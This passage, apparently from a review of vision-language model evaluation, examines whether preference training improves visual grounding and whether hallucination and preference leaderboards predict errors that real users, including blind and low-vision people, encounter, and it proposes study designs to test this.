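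VIGIL provides two more direct tests of grounding. Xiao and colleagues divided POPE questions by how much the model's predictions changed without the image. VIGIL beat DPO by 9.3 points on the questions that depended most on the image and by 0.7 on those that depended least. VIGIL also raised accuracy at locating a described object in a picture from 45.2% to 49.5%, while DPO lowered it to 44.8%. Locating objects was not part of the training, and a model can't improve at it by being cautious, so this gain is stronger evidence than another hallucination score. However, the main results include neither coverage nor answer length.

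RLHF-V's test of grounding is less convincing. Yu, Yao and colleagues measured how much more often models hallucinate common objects in scenes where those objects usually appear, such as a person in a street. The increase averaged 1.7 points for RLHF-V and 9.2 for LLaVA-1.5, which they take as a sign that RLHF-V relies less on associations between scenes and objects. But RLHF-V hallucinated these objects less often overall. Relative to each model's usual rate, the increase was just over 40% for both, so the training made these hallucinations rarer but no less dependent on the scene.

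### A comparison that could separate the explanations

A researcher could test four versions of one model on the same new photographs:

1. the model before preference training
2. the same model, with its answers shortened to match the trained model's coverage
3. the model after training on the pairs
4. the model after training on the same pairs without images

The photographs should come from outside the usual collections. RLAIF-V, for example, was trained partly on COCO images and on the kind of description prompt that Object HalBench uses, and the human ratings of RLHF-V and RLAIF-V reused questions from existing benchmarks. People who don't know which version wrote an answer would mark every unsupported claim and count the correct details. A judge model could then check more answers, if it comes from a different family than the labeler and the researcher has measured its errors on each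 version separately.

If version 3 makes fewer false claims than version 2 at equal length and coverage, the training did more than shorten the answers. If it also makes fewer than version 4, the model learned something from the images. If versions 3 and 4 do equally well and both make fewer false claims than version 2, the reduction is real but comes from improvements in how the model writes rather than in how it uses the images.

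The human check would have to be larger than the ones so far. With 146 answers per model, a study can reliably detect a difference in the share of answers with a hallucination only if it is at least about 16 percentage points. Detecting a drop from 50% to 40% would take nearly 400 answers for each version.

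## Whether rankings predict reliability in use

Most people who choose a vision-language model never test it themselves. They look at a ranking and assume that the model at the top will mislead them less often than the one in tenth place. That is an assumption about reliability in use, meaning how seldom a model misleads people on the tasks they bring to it. A ranking could predict any of three things:

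- **Other benchmarks:** whether the same models finish in a similar order on another test
- **Changed conditions:** whether the order holds when the pictures, the questions or the number of attempts change
- **Errors in use:** whether higher-ranked models mislead fewer of the people who use them

Most of the evidence below concerns other benchmarks and changed conditions, which are much easier to test than errors in use.

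### From one benchmark to another

Some automatic benchmarks rank models almost exactly as an arena does, so rankings can transfer between tests that measure much the same thing. Rankings transfer less well between tests of ability and tests of hallucination. *Beneath the Scores* (Gong, Sun and Liu, 2026) compares five systems that answer questions about videos. CG-Bench requires a system to find the few seconds of a long video that contain the answer. The part of LVBench in the table also tests whether systems can follow events over time. VideoHallucer contains basic questions about what a video shows and questions about invented content.

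| System | CG-Bench | LVBench (part) | VideoHallucer, basic | VideoHallucer, invented content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA | 40.2% | 60.3% | 88.3% | 45.8% |
| VideoMind-7B | 38.4% | 54.8% | 76.3% | 64.6% |
| Video-R1 | 35.3% | 59.8% | 81.1% | 55.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.2% | 58.1% | 74.6% | 68.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 31.4% | 54.8% | 76.4% | 64.3% |

EVA leads on both tests of ability but comes last on invented content. Gong and colleagues conclude that higher ability scores do not reliably mean fewer hallucinations. But five systems are too few to support a general rule, and the contrast comes mostly from EVA. The rank correlation between CG-Bench and the questions about invented content is −0.5 with EVA and zero without it.

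The two VideoHallucer columns rank the five systems in exactly opposite orders, which suggests another explanation. The systems may differ mainly in how readily they answer yes, which would produce this pattern, as it does on POPE. If so, EVA may be no worse than the others at detecting what is missing from a video.

Benchmarks can also disagree because a scoring method stops working on new material. DR.V, a program that checks the claims in an answer against frames from the video, separated three of the systems by more than 20 points on its own benchmark, but on CG-Bench it found hallucinations in nearly every answer. When Gong and colleagues showed the systems the right part of the video instead of a random part, accuracy rose by about 17 points, but the DR.V score barely changed. Before trusting a hallucination score on new material, a developer can check whether it responds to a change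 whose effect is already known.

An overall rank can also hide large differences between skills. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tests 21 visual abilities, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first outright in 11 of them. Qwen-3.8-Max came first outright in five and beat GPT-6 Astra at perceiving colors. For someone who wants help matching clothes, that result is more useful than the overall ranking.

### Measuring which cues a model trusts

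POPE's random and adversarial sets showed that a model's rank can depend on which absent objects it is asked about. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, found the same when they ranked 18 open-weight models by errors on questions about random objects, and again by hallucinations about objects that the scene suggests, such as a remote control in a living room that has none. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.15.

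They then tried to predict which models would fail under new conditions by measuring how much each model relies on a misleading cue. For scene context, the procedure is as follows:

1. Take 100 labeled photographs and erase one object from each, such as a keyboard, leaving the monitor and mouse that usually accompany it.
2. Ask the model whether the erased object is there.
3. Ask about an unrelated absent object, such as a giraffe, in the same edited photograph.
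4. Subtract the error on the unrelated object from the error on the erased one.

If a model reports the keyboard in 45% of cases and the giraffe in 5%, its reliance on context is 40 percentage points. The subtraction removes errors caused by the editing or by a general tendency to answer yes. To measure reliance on printed words, the researchers paste in a label that names an absent object and compare the result with the result for a label that names the object in the picture.

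The predicted error on a new set of questions is

predicted error = ordinary error + reliance × share of questions on which the cue misleads.

Suppose model A has an ordinary error of 6% and a reliance of 40 points, while model B has 10% and 10 points. If the cue misleads on 2% of questions, A should err on 6.8% and B on 10.2%. If it misleads on 80%, A should err on 38% and B on 18%. Their error rates are equal when the cue misleads on about 13% of questions, so no single ranking can be right both below and above that rate.

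The table shows how well reliance predicted which models would fail on tests built by others or on unedited photographs. The last column gives the corresponding correlation for a simpler predictor, how readily a model says yes when asked about unrelated objects that are absent. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Test | Models | Correlation with reliance | Correlation with readiness to say yes |
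|---|---|---|---|
| Objects with a misleading handwritten sticker | 30 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| Same | 9 held out | 0.93 (0.58 to 1.00) | 0.55 |
| DASH-B, absent objects | 30 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Same | 9 held out | 0.80 (0.16 to 1.00) | 0.98 |
| COCO, absent objects that the scene suggests | 18 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

The nine held-out models are the fairest test, because Mohammad and Younis did not use them to design the measure and set their reliance predictions before those models answered the test questions. The result for stickers is strong even at the lower end of its interval. For DASH-B, the interval runs from a weak relationship to a perfect one, and a model's readiness to say yes predicts failures better than reliance does. Among the nine models, reliance added nothing once the researchers controlled for that readiness.

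Reliance also depends on the cue and the form of the question, so a developer can't measure "robustness" once and apply the result everywhere. Models that relied on the scene did not tend to rely on printed text as well (correlation −0.34, interval −0.76 to 0.20). When the researchers asked models to name the object in their own words, reliance on stickers had almost no correlation (−0.02) with reliance measured by yes-or-no questions. Once they measured reliance with free answers too, it again predicted which models the real stickers would mislead, with a correlation of 0.79 across ten further models.

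### What POPE picks when the questions change

Mohammad and Younis also compared ways of choosing one model from 21. The table shows how many percentage points higher the chosen model's error was than the best model's, on average, so lower is better. In the last three columns, about 80% of the questions are about objects that the scene suggests but that are absent. OpenImages and Objects365 are photo collections like COCO.

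| How to choose | Random objects | Suggested objects, half absent | COCO, mostly misleading | OpenImages, mostly misleading | Objects365, mostly misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest errors on POPE | 1.3 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 21.2 | 13.4 |
| Fewest false alarms on POPE's adversarial set | 4.5 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Predicted error | 1.6 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| At random | 4.3 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 11.1 | 8.7 |

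The model with the fewest errors on POPE was a good choice for questions about random objects, but it was much worse than a model drawn at random for misleading questions on OpenImages and Objects365. POPE's results could still have been used to choose well for the misleading questions, since the model with the fewest false alarms on its adversarial set was nearly the best available. That model did well partly because the test design favors cautious models, as most of the objects are absent, and it was a poor choice for questions about random objects.

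The predicted error did reasonably well in every column. In a further test on new images, with the choices fixed in advance, selecting a model by predicted error rather than ordinary error lowered the selected model's error from 30.4% to 18.8% on OpenImages and Objects365. It made no clear difference on COCO because nearly all the models answered the misleading questions correctly, though the researchers had expected a gain there.

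The method needs 650 to 1,200 labeled questions from the new collection to calibrate the program that estimates how often the cue misleads. A developer with 650 labeled questions similar to the ones users will ask could choose a model about as well by testing the candidates on them directly. The prediction is more useful when one set of labels has to be used for several kinds of question. So far, the evidence covers only open-weight models and mostly yes-or-no questions about objects.

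### Vague questions

Benchmark questions are usually complete and clear, but people often send a photograph and ask "How do I remove this?" In *What Users Leave Unsaid*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) collected 653 such questions from Korean online communities. GPT-5.1 rewrote each one to state the missing information, and people checked the rewrites. A judge model then scored answers to both versions against a short checklist.

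| Model | Original question | Rewritten question |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.5% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5 | 48.0% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 45.2% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 21.2% | 43.0% |

The models rank in almost the same order on the rewritten questions as on the originals, apart from a near tie at the top. But rewriting greatly narrows the smallest model's gap to the others. GPT-5 Nano trailed GPT-5 by 27 points on the questions people really asked and by 15 on the rewritten versions. In a pilot with 100 English questions, rewriting raised scores by only 3 to 7 points and left the order of the same four models unchanged.

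Choi and colleagues attribute the gains to clearer questions, but the rewritten questions also described some of what the photographs show. For example, "How do I remove this?" became a question about the metal fitting left behind by a white ceiling hook, so a model no longer had to recognize the fitting itself. The gains therefore reflect help with both working out what someone wants and identifying what the photograph shows.

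The scores are also lower than a typical user would see, because the researchers removed questions that earlier models answered well. Because the checklist rewards complete answers, an answer can score low for leaving something out even if it says nothing false.

### Longer conversations

Many benchmarks use one question per image, while people ask follow-up questions and build on earlier answers. *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents CEDI, a test in which a model such as GPT-4o simulates a user with a goal, for example a visually impaired person looking for the restroom in a restaurant. The simulated user's questions include ordinary ones, follow-ups, questions about plausible but absent objects, and questions with false assumptions. People marked the hallucinations in these conversations and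 in ordinary captions for three models.

| Model | Caption sentences with a hallucination | Conversation sentences with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 15.0% | 26.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 18.3% | 38.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 with OPERA | 44.7% | 48.9% |

All three models hallucinated more in conversations than in captions, but their ranking stayed the same. This is some evidence that caption rankings carry over to conversations, though three models would keep the same order by chance one time in six. The difference between the first two models grew from 3 points in captions to 12 in conversations, so someone who saw only the caption results might have thought the choice between them hardly mattered.

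Trick questions only partly explain the higher rates. When Li and colleagues left out the questions about absent objects and false assumptions, the average per-object CHAIR score for three models was still 45%, compared with 29% for captions. Earlier answers also seem to contribute. The hallucination rate stayed between about 21% and 25% for models without access to the previous turns, but rose from 26% to around 30% for models with access. Models tended to repeat and elaborate on their earlier answers.

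CEDI also tested whether improvements on standard benchmarks carry over to conversations. Of four methods for reducing hallucination, only RLAIF-V consistently lowered it. The other three did about as well as the unmodified models or worse. RLAIF-V's success is further evidence that its preference training taught the model something more general than how to write safer captions.

The users in these conversations were simulated, and the questioner was looking for mistakes, so the rates do not estimate how often real users encounter hallucinations. But when people ranked conversations about 50 images by how natural they seemed, they ranked CEDI's significantly higher than POPE's questions.

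### Right once, or right every time

Someone who uses a model for the same task every day needs it to be right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 easy prompts, some with images, in groups of four close variants. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, but the same five averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants.

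Some of this drop is arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. Readers of a leaderboard could calculate this from the single-try score, but few would.

The leading models' single-try scores differed by at most two points, but their consistency scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Models that look tied on an ordinary benchmark can therefore differ noticeably for someone who uses them repeatedly.

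Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text. The leading models are therefore probably less consistent on prompts with images than they are on average. Kelly and colleagues chose starting prompts that at least one of five models had failed, so these figures do not measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general. The figures also include all wrong answers, whether or not they are hallucinations.

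### Choosing the best of eight answers

Some of the most favorable evidence for preference benchmarks concerns judge models. Hu and colleagues tested whether judges that score well on Multimodal RewardBench 2 are also more useful on other tasks. For each prompt, a model wrote eight answers, and a judge picked one through a knockout tournament. They did this with seven judges and two answering models on each of four other benchmarks, then scored the chosen answers.

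The judges that scored higher on Multimodal RewardBench 2 also tended to pick higher-scoring answers, with a correlation above 0.8 for every benchmark and answering model. With only seven judges, a single correlation of 0.8 could reflect a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to nearly 1. Eight such results are more convincing, although they all come from the same judges. The gains in accuracy were also large enough to matter. On EMMA, a test of reasoning about images, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32% to 45% when GPT-5 chose among its answers.

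This is good evidence that a developer can use the benchmark to choose a judge for selecting answers. It is much weaker evidence of reliability in use, because the best of eight answers can still be false. In the EMMA example, 55% of the chosen answers were wrong, and a user who saw only the chosen answer would not know whether it was wrong.

The experiment also ranks judges by how well they select outputs, and does not test whether a model's leaderboard rank predicts the errors that model makes. Three of the four benchmarks involve generating or editing images, where a judge can select a better image without making any text more truthful. Choosing from more answers can also amplify a judge's bias. A judge that favors informative answers is more likely to find a detailed but false one among eight answers than among two.

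### Errors that people meet

The studies by Gong, Mohammad, Li, Choi, Kelly, Hu and their colleagues all score model outputs, and none follows people who relied on those outputs. They therefore do not show whether a higher rank on a hallucination or preference leaderboard means fewer errors for users.

Blind and low-vision people are an important group to study because they already use vision-language models every day and often can't check the answers themselves. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026) reports a diary study in which blind and low-vision participants used an application built on a vision-language model in daily life and were encouraged to fill in a short survey after each use. The paper also notes that in earlier research, prototypes based on GPT-4o handled simple questions about still scenes well but failed when users wanted spatial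 guidance as their surroundings changed.

A diary study can record tasks that no benchmark includes. But a study of one application can't show whether a higher-ranked model would have made fewer mistakes, and participants can't report a false description they had no reason to doubt.

Their photographs also differ from those in most benchmarks. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) examines how well models identify products when the photograph is blurred or rotated, or when part of the product is outside the frame. It warns that a caption with serious errors can still look reasonable when compared with a reference text. "A can of tomato soup" shares most of its words with "a can of tomato sauce", but someone relying on the wrong caption could cook with the wrong product.

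Other researchers have started to build tests around what these users need. *Exploring the Use of VLMs for Navigation Assistance for People with Blindness* (2026) evaluates whether models understand scenes, judge distances and plan routes reliably enough. Kim, An and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?*, argue that existing automatic judges are inadequate for evaluating descriptions for these users, for example because they agree too little with people or cannot follow long instructions. Better tests may predict the errors users encounter more closely than POPE does, but researchers would still have to check this against real use.

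The top model in Asadi and colleagues' chest X-ray comparison was the text-only one, so a hospital that relied on the ranking would have chosen a model that can't see X-rays.

### A study that could settle the question

Researchers could directly test whether rankings predict reliability by giving blind and low-vision volunteers one application that uses 20 models, including several with nearly the same rank. For each new request, the application would pick a model at random and keep it for the whole conversation. Without random assignment, careful users might choose the better models, which would make those models look more reliable than they are.

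Sighted checkers who don't know which model answered would review the photographs and the conversation, mark every false claim and important omission, and judge how much harm each could do. The researchers would promptly tell the participant about any serious error, and ask whether they had believed the answer and what they did as a result. The study would have to exclude tasks such as identifying medicines or crossing a road, where a correction could come too late.

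The main result for each model would be the share of requests in which the user believed a serious false claim. Before collecting any data, the researchers would record each model's position on several rankings:

- overall accuracy on POPE, and false alarms on its adversarial set
- invented objects on AMBER, at equal coverage
- an arena's ratings, with and without style control
- reliance on scene context and on printed text
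- consistency across repeated and reworded questions

The researchers could then see which ranking best predicts the errors that people believed. Newer models are likely to rank higher and also to make fewer mistakes, so a strong correlation across all 20 models might reflect only general progress. They should also check whether each ranking predicts errors among models released at about the same time.

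Two hundred volunteers submitting 50 requests each could supply 10,000 requests, or 500 for each of 20 models. For a model that misleads users 10% of the time, the margin of error would be a little under three points. The small number of models would be a bigger limitation. A correlation of 0.7 across 20 models would have a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 0.9, and collecting more requests would barely narrow it.

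If the volunteers agree, the researchers could test more models on the saved photographs and opening questions and have checkers mark the answers. This would not show whether a user would have believed an error or caught it with a follow-up question, but the researchers could use the original 20 models to measure how closely errors in opening answers track the errors that users believe. Radiologists would need a separate trial with their own images, because a ranking that works for photographs of groceries may not work for X-rays.
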